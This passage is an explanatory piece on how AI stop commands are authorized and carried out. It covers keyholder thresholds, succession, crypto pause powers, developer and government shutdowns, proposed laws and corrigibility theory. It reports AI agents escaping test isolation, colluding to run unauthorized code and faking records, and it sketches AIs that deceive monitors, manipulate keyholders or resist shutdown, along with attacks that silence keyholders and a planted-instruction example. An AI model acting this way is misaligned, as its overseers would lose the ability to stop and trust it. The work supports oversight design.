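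If validators with 60% of the deposits are active, for example, the absent 40% has to shrink to 30%, since 60 is two-thirds of 90, so the absent validators lose a quarter of their deposits. If only 30% are active, the absent 70% has to shrink to 15%, a loss of almost four-fifths.

The leak first came into use in May 2023. Ethereum stopped finalizing blocks on the evening of 11 May and again on 12 May. Thiery (2023), in *Cascading Network Effects on Ethereum's Finality*, traces the problem to two widely used validator programs, Prysm and Teku, which struggled to process old votes. The second interruption lasted eight epochs according to EthStaker's *Finality issue May 2023* (2023) and nine according to SolanaFloor's *A Post-Mortem of Ethereum's Mainnet Two Outages*. An epoch is 6.4 minutes, so both figures are under an hour. Participation fell to about 30% at one point, according to Blockworks'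 *Ethereum Devs Issue Final Report on Finality SNAFU*.

The leak's penalties began during the second interruption, but an hour was far too short for them to raise the participating validators' share of the vote from 30% to two-thirds. Ethereum recovered because the absent validators came back, and software updates then fixed the underlying fault. The episode showed that the leak starts when it should, but did not test whether it can restore finality when validators stay absent.

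### Replacing lost keyholders

Replacing a lost keyholder restores the original protection, whereas lowering the threshold lets fewer people authorize a command. If the keyholders use separate signatures, five of them can sign a command for the gate to replace the lost keyholder's public key with a new one.

If they hold shares of a single key, they can create new shares without putting the key back together. In Shamir's scheme, keyholders 1 to 5 can recover the secret D from their shares with fixed weights:

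D = λ₁q(1) + λ₂q(2) + … + λ₅q(5)

To reshare it, each of the five hides their own share q(i) in a new random polynomial hᵢ of degree four and sends the value hᵢ(j) to each member j of the new group. Member j then combines the five values with the same weights:

new share of j = λ₁h₁(j) + λ₂h₂(j) + … + λ₅h₅(j)

The new shares lie on a new polynomial that still has the value D at zero, so the gate's public key stays the same, and nobody has seen the secret. But five old shares would still reveal it, so the keyholders have to destroy enough of them to leave fewer than five.

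Both methods need five working keyholders, so neither works after the third loss. To cover that case, the developer has to arrange succession beforehand. Each keyholder can name a successor, whose public key the gate stores but does not accept until the keyholder has been silent for a set time. When the successor's key becomes valid, the gate should disable the old one so that a keyholder who reappears does not add an eighth vote.

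### Two deaths and an arrest

Suppose the developer still requires five approvals for a stop, and every keyholder signs a check-in each Monday. If a keyholder misses two check-ins in a row, the gate lowers the stop threshold by one, though never below three. After four misses in a row, the keyholder's successor takes over. The gate restores the threshold to five once all seven seats are filled again. The table gives the chance that a stop fails if each working keyholder responds within ten minutes 70% of the time.

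| Date in 2027 | Event | Five approvals, no fallback | With both fallback rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | All seven keyholders check in | 35% | 35% (5 of 7) |
| 3 March | The first keyholder dies | 58% | 58% (5 of 6) |
| 11 March | The second keyholder dies | 83% | 83% (5 of 5) |
| 15 March | The first has missed two check-ins | 83% | 47% (4 of 5) |
| 22 March | The second has missed two check-ins | 83% | 16% (3 of 5) |
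| 23 March | Police arrest the third and seize the key | 100% | 35% (3 of 4) |
| 29 March | The first successor takes over | 100% | 16% (3 of 5) |
| 5 April | The second successor takes over | 100% | 7% (3 of 6) |
| 19 April | The third successor takes over | 100% | 35% (5 of 7) |

With the fallback rules, the keyholders always have some chance of stopping the AI, even after 23 March, when nobody could otherwise stop it. But the rules don't take effect until 15 March, so for four days an attempt to stop the AI fails 83% of the time.

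A stop is more likely to succeed on 5 April, when one seat is still empty, than on 19 April, when all seven are filled. If the developer trusts three keyholders to stop the AI in early April, it has little reason to require five at other times. A fixed threshold of three, with the same succession rule, would do at least as well on every date in the table. Falling thresholds make more sense for commands that normally need many approvals, such as a restart, because otherwise a group that has lost three members could never restart the AI.

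The keyholders could also have acted sooner. They presumably knew about the first death within days, and until 23 March five people could still approve a replacement. Waiting for a successor to take over automatically should be the last resort. It is especially risky after an arrest, because whoever seized the key may be able to sign with it for the next four weeks.

### Silencing the keyholders and waiting

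An attacker can exploit any rule that gives power to the remaining keyholders when one doesn't sign. If a three-of-three rule drops to two-of-three after 90 days without the third signature, two dishonest trustees can gain control just by keeping the third from signing for that long.

Suppose the act threshold in the running example fell the same way the stop threshold does. A thief with three keys would normally need two more to authorize an action. With a falling threshold, the thief could instead block two other keyholders' check-ins for about two weeks, which may be much easier than stealing their keys. An AI with access to its operators' network might also be able to block check-ins. Blocking a keyholder for four weeks would give that person's vote to the successor, whom the attacker may have bribed.

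The gate can't tell a dead keyholder from one whose messages aren't getting through. Ethereum has the same problem if its network splits in two. Each side treats the other as absent and reduces its voting weight, until both can finalize contradictory records. *Byzantine Attacks Exploiting Penalties in Ethereum PoS* (2024) describes how malicious validators could speed this up and use the weight reductions to gain voting power. A developer who runs copies of the gate in two places would face a similar danger if the act threshold could fall, because two groups cut off from each other might approve conflicting actions. Stop commands don't carry this danger because they cannot conflict with each other.

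The act threshold should never fall. An attack that lowers the stop threshold only makes a false stop easier. For succession, the waiting period has to be long enough for a silenced keyholder to notice and reach the gate by another route, perhaps in person, and one valid signature should restart the wait. A longer wait makes the attack harder but leaves the seat empty for longer after a real death.

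### When the power to stop expires

Some designers make the power to stop a system expire, because they fear that someone will misuse it. Balancer, a service for trading cryptocurrencies from shared pools of deposits, originally set such a limit. Balancer's *Emergency Pause* explains that the core programs could be paused only in their first three months. Users could still withdraw their money during a pause. After the three months, nobody could pause the programs, and Balancer described its service as "unstoppable".

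Later pools had a pause window of six months. A 2024 proposal to Balancer's voters, *Payload PR*, noted that the window had expired for the pools then in use, and that pausing could have prevented all the losses in a theft the year before. It proposed a new version, v6, with a four-year window, but acknowledged that somebody might coerce those in charge into pausing the pools for a long time. The older v5 pools kept operating, though they could no longer be paused.

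On 3 November 2025, attackers exploited a rounding error to take more than $100 million from Balancer pools on nine blockchains, according to Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). The main losses were in v5 pools whose pause window had expired, according to ForkLog's summary of Balancer's preliminary report. An automatic monitoring system suspended the v6 pools. The full post-mortem, as reported in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*, put the exploit at $121.1 million. Balancer and others protected or recovered $45.7 million of this, including $19.3 million that the pause saved in v6 pools.

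A valid pause might not have saved all the money in the older pools. The timeline in Rekt's *Balancer* shows that the emergency controls were working within 20 minutes of the first alert, and by then the attackers had probably taken much of the money. But the pause window on the older pools had expired, which removed any chance of limiting the loss. Balancer's designers had fixed the end date when they released the software, before they could know how long people would keep money in it. If a developer sets an expiry date on the power to stop an AI, the gate should refuse to run the AI past that date unless the keyholders have renewed the power.

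Lido, a service that pools people's deposits in Ethereum, limits the stop power in a different way. Its token holders govern it by votes that can take days, but Lido's *GateSeal* describes a "panic button" that lets a committee pause withdrawals and certain other functions immediately. Each GateSeal works only once, expires within a year even if unused, and can pause functions for at most 14 days. Lido's *Emergency Brakes* lists one committee that needs three of six signatures for an 11-day pause.

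The same six people can make the pause indefinite, but only with five signatures and only while a formal dispute over Lido's governance is under way. *LIP-28* explains that this quorum is higher because the effect lasts longer and the decision is less urgent.

Lido made the GateSeals inconvenient to renew to push its voters towards a permanent solution. In three years, no committee used one. *CircuitBreaker*, a 2026 proposal, replaces them with a single program that does not expire. A committee still loses its power over a function after pausing it once, and it loses all its pause powers if it fails to send a signed "heartbeat" message at least once a year. A committee that misses the deadline cannot restore its own powers, so the token holders have to reappoint it or choose another. One supporter argued that the old system could leave Lido unprotected between the expiry of one GateSeal and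 the start of the next.

A heartbeat is better than a fixed expiry date because it lets an active committee keep its power and eventually replaces an absent one. But if the heartbeat is only yearly, a loss can go unnoticed for months, as it can with a yearly key check.

The new program pauses functions for 21 days, long enough for two five-day votes, a four-day timelock and a week of preparation, after which they resume automatically. Under the same rule, an AI would restart without anyone's approval, perhaps because the keyholders were too busy with the emergency to vote. A developer can instead let the power to stop expire after use and still require five approvals to restart. Two keyholders who had stopped the AI could not stop it again until their colleagues renewed their power, which would prevent the repeated stops mentioned earlier.

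### Emergencies measured in minutes

If an AI can do serious damage in an hour, only a few of these measures help during the emergency. A delay on actions helps if it is already in force, because the keyholders can cancel an action before it starts. A single-use stop helps if its holders can act immediately. Resharing, succession and thresholds that fall after days of silence restore control later, so the keyholders can restart the AI or respond to the next emergency.

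The approval threshold can drop within minutes if the delay begins when somebody requests a stop. Suppose the gate requires five approvals for the first ten minutes and three after that. With the earlier figures, 65% of stops succeed within the ten minutes. Another 32% take effect at the ten-minute mark, because three or four keyholders have signed by then. With a fixed threshold of three, the same 97% of stops succeed, and most of them take effect sooner.

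The slower version gives the other keyholders ten minutes to object, which may be worthwhile if a false stop would be very harmful. But the gate then has to distinguish signed refusals from silence. Otherwise, three keyholders could halt the AI by waiting ten minutes, even if the other four had read the evidence and refused.

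## Who can order and carry out the shutdown of a frontier AI today?

In the running example, the gate carries out any valid stop command. With today's frontier AI systems, the most capable ones, the people who can order a stop are often not the people who can carry it out. For example, a government official may have authority over a developer but no access to its servers, and the data center technician who can switch them off has no authority to decide when. A stop works only if the order reaches someone able and willing to carry it out.

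Feldgoise and colleagues use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control of a switch, who may not be the AI's developer. Before ordering a stop, an official has to find the source of the incident, which switch would end it with the least disruption, who owns that switch and how to contact them. Somebody then has to check that the stop worked. The developer may only need to block one internet address if a criminal is misusing a commercial model, but several owners may have to act together if an AI has escaped without its operator's knowledge.

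*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper by Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), puts the shutdown options in order, with the most costly and least precise last.

| Step | Who can take it | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the activity | Developer or company using the AI | The AI hides what it is doing, or nobody watches closely enough |
| Disconnect the AI and revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud provider | The AI has accounts or passwords that nobody knows about |
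| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on computers outside the developer's control |
| Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator refuses or does not answer, and a court order takes time |
| Force network companies to cut the connections | Internet carriers and exchanges | Officials miss one connection, or their legal powers prove unsuitable |
| Cut the facility off from the power grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps it running, or the AI uses computers abroad |

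Cutting an AI's network connections is hard because every company involved has to act. If there are ten companies, and each has an independent 95% chance of disconnecting the AI in time, all ten will succeed only about 60% of the time. This is in effect a ten-of-ten quorum with a blocking set of one.

Having several steps should make stopping an AI more reliable, since a later step can work if an earlier one fails. But Colgan and colleagues warn that a capable AI could cause several failures at once. It might send its operators false monitoring data, deceive the people who would order a shutdown, or take over the computers that would carry it out.

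### From alert to shutdown at OpenAI

OpenAI revised its shutdown procedure after an incident in July 2026. According to its report *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing the hacking skills of AI agents it meant to isolate from one another and the internet. The agents escaped, and on 11 July they began running commands on the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July, after noticing suspicious activity on its own systems. Perez recounts that Hugging Face had by then detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source.

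OpenAI could have ended the tests earlier, but the people with the authority to do so did not understand what was happening. In late May, one internal team had seen an agent use an improvised message board and gain forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board. Their staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected server, and the tests resumed. Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, wrote to OpenAI that its security systems had also flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and that the tests had continued.

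Casar was responding to a letter dated 31 August in which OpenAI answered questions from members of Congress. Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities". For now, people decide whether to shut down. Automated monitors look for dangerous or misaligned actions and page researchers and security engineers. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects these responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. Its eventual goal is fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems.

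The 30-minute rule favors stopping when there is doubt, but a person still has to carry out the pause, so the activity could continue if nobody answers the page. Suppose each responder, like the keyholders in the running example, has a 70% chance of answering in any ten-minute period. One responder would fail to answer within 30 minutes 2.7% of the time, and two independent responders would both fail 0.07% of the time. OpenAI could prevent this failure with a dead-man switch that pauses the activity automatically unless somebody cancels the alert in time.

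An AI agent can also do a lot in thirty minutes. In the July incident, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another told it to go ahead and set a six-minute deadline, and the first agent ran the code. An automatic shutdown would not have to wait for a human, but it would probably cause more false stops. That seems acceptable for a test run, where a false stop only interrupts an experiment. A false stop would do much more harm if the same mechanism could shut down ChatGPT.

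A shutdown procedure only helps if someone is monitoring the AI. OpenAI had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but they did not cover the July tests. The company estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model can use software tools during training or tests and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was involved in the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that monitoring adds about a fifth to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

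OpenAI has also stopped a model before it caused any harm outside the company. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company suspended its staff's access to a model for long tasks after it behaved in ways that earlier tests had missed. The company restored limited access after developing new tests and adding monitoring. Stopping was relatively easy because the developer had full control of the model and no paying customers were using it.

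### An automatic stop at Anthropic

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ends some test runs without waiting for a person. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated classifier that sorts a model's actions into acceptable and dangerous ones. If a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company mentions no time limit for the person's review, but a limit matters less once the task has ended.

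Anthropic has used a similar classifier in some of its riskier training, with changes meant to avoid rewarding a model for evading it. If training taught a model to hide its escape attempts from the classifier, the automatic stop would become less reliable as the model became more capable.

Anthropic introduced these measures after discovering three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during tests. In a separate letter to the company, Casar (2026) notes that the earliest happened in April and went undetected for about three months. He also complains that Anthropic did not fully explain its rules for reporting incidents to its leadership, the government and the people affected.

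Human reviewers can mistake real warnings for false alarms. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes done this with automatic warnings about faulty training tasks, which left those tasks in use for too long. Under OpenAI's rule, an engineer hurrying in the twenty-ninth minute could likewise declare a genuine alert false.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government order may also force a developer to stop an AI, as in the June 2026 withdrawal mentioned earlier. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The two shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had made it identify software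 vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat without giving details. The models were still available when the deadline passed.

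At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a written order to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on its own staff. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., more than four and a half hours after the letter arrived and nine hours after the phone call. Anthropic did not believe there was an emergency, so these times do not show how quickly it could act in one.

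Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that the method was narrow and had revealed only minor, known vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, also gives the government's side, as described by David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that the method could help make a cyber weapon work, and that the government imposed the order reluctantly after Anthropic refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model.

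If Anthropic was right, this was a false stop. Its later tests support that view, since every model it tried, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit demonstration, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result. Even if the government was right about the danger, the stop was much broader than the order, because Anthropic had no way to cut off only foreign nationals.

On 26 June the government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, as Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick publicly confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

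Anthropic's new filter blocked the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged harmless coding requests more often. Researchers at the Commerce Department tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also promised designated government partners more early access to future models for testing before release.

### An order with an uncertain legal basis

The Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on what US companies may send to foreign countries or people. It can write to a single company and immediately require a licence for a particular export, without consulting the public first. Rozenshtein notes that the department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China, but that this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model. He considers the legal argument plausible, but notes that export controls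 have not traditionally covered foreigners' use of software over the internet.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more doubtful. The letter cited a rule on military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered all foreign nationals. It is also unclear whether answering a user's question counts as exporting a model. The user receives the answer but not the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Export regulators have traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. But they could reply that foreign companies can train their own models on Fable 5's answers to acquire some of its abilities.

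A lawsuit filed on 23 June challenged the order, and the government lifted the controls a week later. Anthropic had complied within hours, without waiting for a court to decide whether the order was lawful. That speed would help in a real emergency, but it makes a mistaken or politically motivated order hard to stop before it takes effect. A later section considers whether any single party should have the power to issue such an order.

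Officials can also ask a company to hold back a model. Perez reports that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request that same month, under voluntary agreements on testing. When OpenAI began a limited preview, it objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a fair and transparent procedure set by law. An executive order from early June did not provide one. Perez points out that it did not specify who may order a halt and expressly declined to authorize mandatory government approval of new models.

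### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), which Representative Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026, would create such a procedure. Perez wrote in October that Congress had not enacted any federal system for stopping AI, and Feldgoise and colleagues still described kill-switch laws as proposals in mid-November.

The bill would give the decision to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the federal cybersecurity agency. The Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but neither could block an order, so the quorum would be one of one.

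To issue an order, the Secretary would have to determine that at least one of the following had happened outside structured testing:

- Somebody or something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut down the AI.
- The AI did something unintended that killed at least ten people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The AI concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
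- The AI pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without permission.

The bill would probably not have authorized the June order, because a user bypassing a model's safeguards does not by itself meet any of these conditions. The July incident is harder to classify. The agents pursued unintended goals and, according to Casar's letter, investigators found them faking records to avoid detection, but they were taking part in a test. The bill defines red-teaming, one kind of structured testing, as taking place in a controlled environment, so the Secretary could argue that the testing exception no longer applied once the agents had escaped. The company could argue that the whole episode was part of an evaluation.

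The company would have to comply while that argument continued. It could petition the Secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the petition would not suspend the order. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the petition would count as refused. The company would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, but the bill gives the court no deadline. If officials did nothing, the AI would therefore stay off, just as it does when permission to run expires.

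Under the bill, the Secretary could order the company to suspend individual accounts, cut off all users or shut the AI down, but the order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users where practicable and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable". The Secretary would have to set a deadline in the order to get a faster response. The bill sets no expiry date for orders and no conditions for restarting the AI, so a mistaken shutdown could last until the Secretary or a court reversed it.

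The maximum fine for disobeying an order would be $20 million a day, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The bill applies to companies that earn at least $500 million a year, or about $1.4 million a day, from the AI in question. The maximum fine would be about fifteen times the daily revenue from the AI for a company at that threshold, and about 15% for one that earned a hundred times as much. The largest developers could therefore afford to disobey for longer, although the government could also take them to court.

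Besides addressing the authority to order a stop, the bill would make the cybersecurity agency write rules requiring companies to maintain a working way to stop their models. It would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and the option of switching to a backup system.

### California, Britain and the European Union

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". By September 2026 he was considering a similar requirement. *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (Governor of California, 2026) names four outside experts to advise the state. Their options included an emergency shutoff for frontier models and independent evaluators inside AI companies.

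Newsom presented the panel's recommendations on 18 November and promoted a kill switch to halt dangerous releases, according to *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026). The recommendations alone do not oblige a developer to do anything.

*You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the British government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September. The headline quotes the objection that superintelligences from the United States would still be a threat. This limits any national switch, because a government has little direct power over developers and servers abroad. But the objection is weaker against a switch for AI that runs on domestic servers, wherever its developer is based.

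The European Union's AI Act treats the ability to stop a system separately from the authority to order it stopped. High-risk systems must have a stop button or similar mechanism, but Perez notes that the law does not specify who may use it or when. For general-purpose models, the European Commission has had the authority since 2 August 2026 to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*. Withdrawing a model from that market does not stop it from running elsewhere or affect copies that have escaped the company's control.

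Perez's count of seven documents with binding stop requirements, out of forty, is therefore a generous estimate of how many provide effective stop powers. None of the forty fully explains how the parties should coordinate a stop or what evidence they must preserve. US state laws require companies to report or assess risks but do not give officials the power to halt a running AI.

### Cutting off the electricity

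If a developer cannot or will not stop an AI, officials might try to cut off its electricity. Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could lawfully do this fast enough.

Colgan and colleagues imagine a medium-sized firm that licenses a frontier model, adapts it for hacking work and runs it on rented servers. The AI breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals and utilities, and demands payments disguised as consulting fees. It also sends the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The original developer has no control over the adapted model or the servers. They chose a moderate danger because officials might quickly disregard legal obstacles if civilization were at stake.

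In this situation, the most realistic way to force a shutdown would be through the courts, which would take time. Even if cutting the grid connection were lawful, it might achieve little, because data centers have backup power. In two recent cases, backup power kept data centers running after they lost their grid connection.

Officials would first have to find the right building. Running a model takes much less computing power than training it, so an AI could operate from many smaller, less visible sites. If it could copy itself to new computers faster than officials could detect it and obtain an order, cutting the power would probably fail. The paper analyzes US law and a hypothetical case, and nobody has tested its conclusion in a real shutdown.

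Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals focus on who should decide to stop an AI and neglect how to stop it. The AI Kill Switch Act partly addresses this gap by requiring companies to maintain a working way to shut down their AI. But in the white paper's example, the firm running the AI would probably earn too little for the bill to cover it. The bill might cover the developer, which could not stop the AI.

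### How often somebody stops a harmful AI

Perez also studied about 1,400 reported cases of harm involving AI. Two language models from different laboratories independently coded each case, using rules Perez had fixed beforehand. Perez found no stop in roughly 80% of the 1,213 cases that remained in the study.

This does not mean that 80% of attempted stops fail. In some cases there may have been nothing left to stop, for instance if a chatbot had already given someone harmful advice. A collection of harmful incidents also leaves out systems that people stopped before any harm occurred. The coding may also contain errors that agreement between two language models might not reveal, because both could misread the same reports in the same way.

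In the study, when somebody could have stopped the AI but did not, what was missing for informational, economic and societal harms was mostly legal or institutional authority. For physical harms and for AI agents, it was mostly the technical capacity to stop the system. Giving an official more power to order shutdowns would therefore help least with the agents that are hardest to control.

Perez proposes requiring a working way to shut down an agent at every site where somebody could halt it, along with emergency powers over infrastructure providers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to maintain a way to shut down their own systems. It would not cover a data center that only rents out the servers an escaped AI is running on.

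## How should an AI respond to an incomplete, disputed or forged stop command?

The gate can stop an AI in two ways. It can operate a switch that cuts the servers' power or revokes the AI's credentials, which halts the AI whether or not it cooperates. Or it can send a command that the AI has to recognize and obey. An AI that obeys the command can do things a switch can't, such as finishing a valve sequence, canceling tasks it has scheduled on other computers and telling its sub-agents to stop.

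A developer can use both the stop command and the switch. The gate sends the command, waits perhaps two minutes for the AI to reach a safe state, and then operates the switch. Without that deadline, an AI could keep running by taking a very long time to shut down safely.

The forum proposal *An AGI kill switch with defined security properties* relies on the switch alone, since custodians who destroy their key shares don't need the AI to obey. One reader replied that a physical server-room switch with keys for several people would work nearly as well, and that the switch was never the weak part, because the AI might convince everyone that it was benevolent or threaten enough of the keyholders. Even with a switch, the AI therefore still needs to accept being stopped.

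Researchers call an AI corrigible if it accepts correction and shutdown by those in charge, without resisting, deceiving or manipulating them. A corrigible AI still needs to be able to tell who is in charge and whether they gave the command.

### Four doubtful commands

Suppose a stop needs three of the seven keyholders, the threshold that matches an act threshold of five. If a command is doubtful, the AI can ignore it, pause irreversible steps such as payments and deletions while somebody checks, or stop at once.

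| What arrives | Ignore it | Pause irreversible steps and check | Stop at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two valid signatures, a third pending | Harm may continue while the third keyholder finds a key | Limits the harm at a small cost | Gives two keyholders a power meant for three |
| Three valid signatures, four objections | Breaks the stop rule | Gives the objectors a delay that the rule doesn't allow | Follows the rule; the objectors can seek a restart |
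| Two valid signatures and one from a revoked key | May ignore a real emergency | Gives a third current keyholder time to sign | Lets a thief with an old key supply the missing approval |
| "Stop" planted in a document | Correct, if the AI also reports it | Lets anyone who can edit a document slow the AI | Lets anyone who can edit a document halt the AI |

Under Schrock's rules for actions, an incomplete set of signatures authorizes nothing, but two valid signatures on a stop are strong evidence that something is wrong. Under the earlier assumptions, with signatures that expire after a day, two keyholders sign by mistake at about the same time in roughly 0.001% of years. In almost 1% of years, there is an emergency in which at least two keyholders sign within ten minutes. A third signs within the same ten minutes in 97.5% of those emergencies, so a short pause will usually end in a valid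 stop if the danger is real. The evidence is weaker if one forged incident report could have fooled both signers.

If only two keyholders have signed after ten minutes, an emergency is still more than twenty times as likely as two independent mistakes. The AI might conclude that it should stop without more signatures, but an AI that lowers the threshold when it finds the evidence convincing could also raise the threshold when it finds the evidence unconvincing. The developer should therefore decide in advance what two signatures can do, either by setting the stop threshold at two or by letting two keyholders order only a ten-minute pause.

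A stop signed by three of the seven keyholders is valid even if the other four object, so the AI should obey it. If the AI weighed objections against signatures, a stop would need four supporters whenever all seven keyholders responded. An AI that had misled four keyholders could then keep running against the wishes of the other three. The four who object may be right that the stop is a mistake, but they should then seek a restart.

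People who object to a stop command might claim that somebody stole a key or coerced a signer. The AI can't quickly check this, and anyone who wanted to keep it running could make the same claim. It should still go to its safe state and let the keyholders investigate while it is off.

Schrock's scheme makes a signed refusal final, so a denied authorization can never be approved later. This rule could be dangerous for a stop command, because a keyholder who refuses to sign may see new logs a few minutes later and change their mind. The gate should then accept that keyholder's signature.

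A developer may revoke a key because its holder has left or a thief has copied it. The old key still produces mathematically correct signatures, and only a current list of keyholders shows that they are no longer valid. Schrock points out that an offline check cannot establish whether an approver's key is still valid. The signer supplies the date on a signature, so a thief could enter one from before the revocation. The gate should instead go by when it received the signature.

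If the gate has a current list, the AI should ignore the revoked key and treat the command as having two signatures. If the gate has lost contact with the list, accepting every old key would let an attacker with three of them halt the AI, but rejecting every key the gate can't confirm would let an attacker block all stops by cutting one connection. A reasonable compromise is for the gate to use its last saved copy of the list. The AI must not be able to edit that list, or it could revoke the keys of people who were about to stop it.

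**A planted "stop".** An AI that reads emails and web pages will sometimes encounter text written to look like an instruction. The *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave, gives quoted text and tool outputs no authority unless an applicable instruction delegates it. In one example, a user pastes in an article that ends with a request to search the user's email for social security numbers and forward them to a stranger. The model should point out the request and ask whether the user meant it, without carrying it out.

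An AI should likewise tell its keyholders about a stop command planted in a document, because it suggests someone is trying to interfere. The AI can also use information from the document without obeying it. If the text warns that a pump is about to fail, the AI can check the pump. If the document contains three valid, current signatures on a stop command, the AI should pass them to the gate, because their authority comes from the keys even when they arrive in an attachment.

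### An AI with a stake in the answer

An AI that decides whether a stop command is valid is deciding whether it will be shut down. If training has given it goals that it can't pursue while it is off, it has a reason to find fault with the command, and it might question a date or ask for one more confirmation. Perez lists "whose knowledge counts" among the questions any arrangement for stopping a system must settle. The AI may know more than anyone about what it is doing, but its conflict of interest makes it a poor judge of its own shutdown. The developer can avoid this conflict by having the gate check the signatures.

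The AI may still be able to influence the keyholders. It might manage their calendars, filter their messages or write the incident report they read before deciding. If it reduced each keyholder's chance of signing within ten minutes from 70% to 50%, the failure rate of a three-of-seven stop would rise from 2.9% to 23%, even with the gate working perfectly and nobody forging anything.

Schrock warns that whoever collects the approvals could show each keyholder a different version of the request while every signature remained valid. The draft recommends showing later signers what earlier ones decided. For a stop command, the developer should also send alarms and logs through a channel the AI can't alter, and someone other than the AI should write the summary.

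### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell studied when an AI would choose to leave its off switch working. The AI can carry out an action, switch itself off, or wait and let a human decide. Let U be the value of the action to the human, and let switching off be worth zero. The AI wants what the human wants but doesn't know U. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth

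E[max(U, 0)]

which can never be less than E[U], the expected value of acting, or zero, the value of switching off. The AI therefore has no reason to disable the switch, and usually has a reason to keep it.

Suppose an AI thinks an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of being worth −20. Acting without asking is worth 4 on average. Asking first is worth 8 on average if the human allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad.

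The advantage of waiting shrinks if the human makes mistakes. If the human decides wrongly with probability ε, waiting is worth 8 − 12ε, which is better than acting only if ε is less than a third. An AI that is 99% sure the action is good expects 9.7 from acting and 9.9 − 10.1ε from waiting, so it should wait only if the human is wrong less than 2% of the time. An overconfident AI therefore has a reason to bypass keyholders even if they judge better than it does.

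The game also assumes that one human holds the button and that the AI's goal is to satisfy that human's preferences. Seven keyholders who disagree do not share a single utility U, and a thief with stolen keys has preferences that the AI shouldn't serve. An AI reasoning this way would therefore have to estimate who was pressing the button before it knew whether to defer, which brings back the conflict of interest.

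### The shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2025) asks for an AI that shuts down when somebody presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems which suggest that these requirements are hard to combine, because agents that satisfy some conditions that seem innocent will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when they must give something up to do so.

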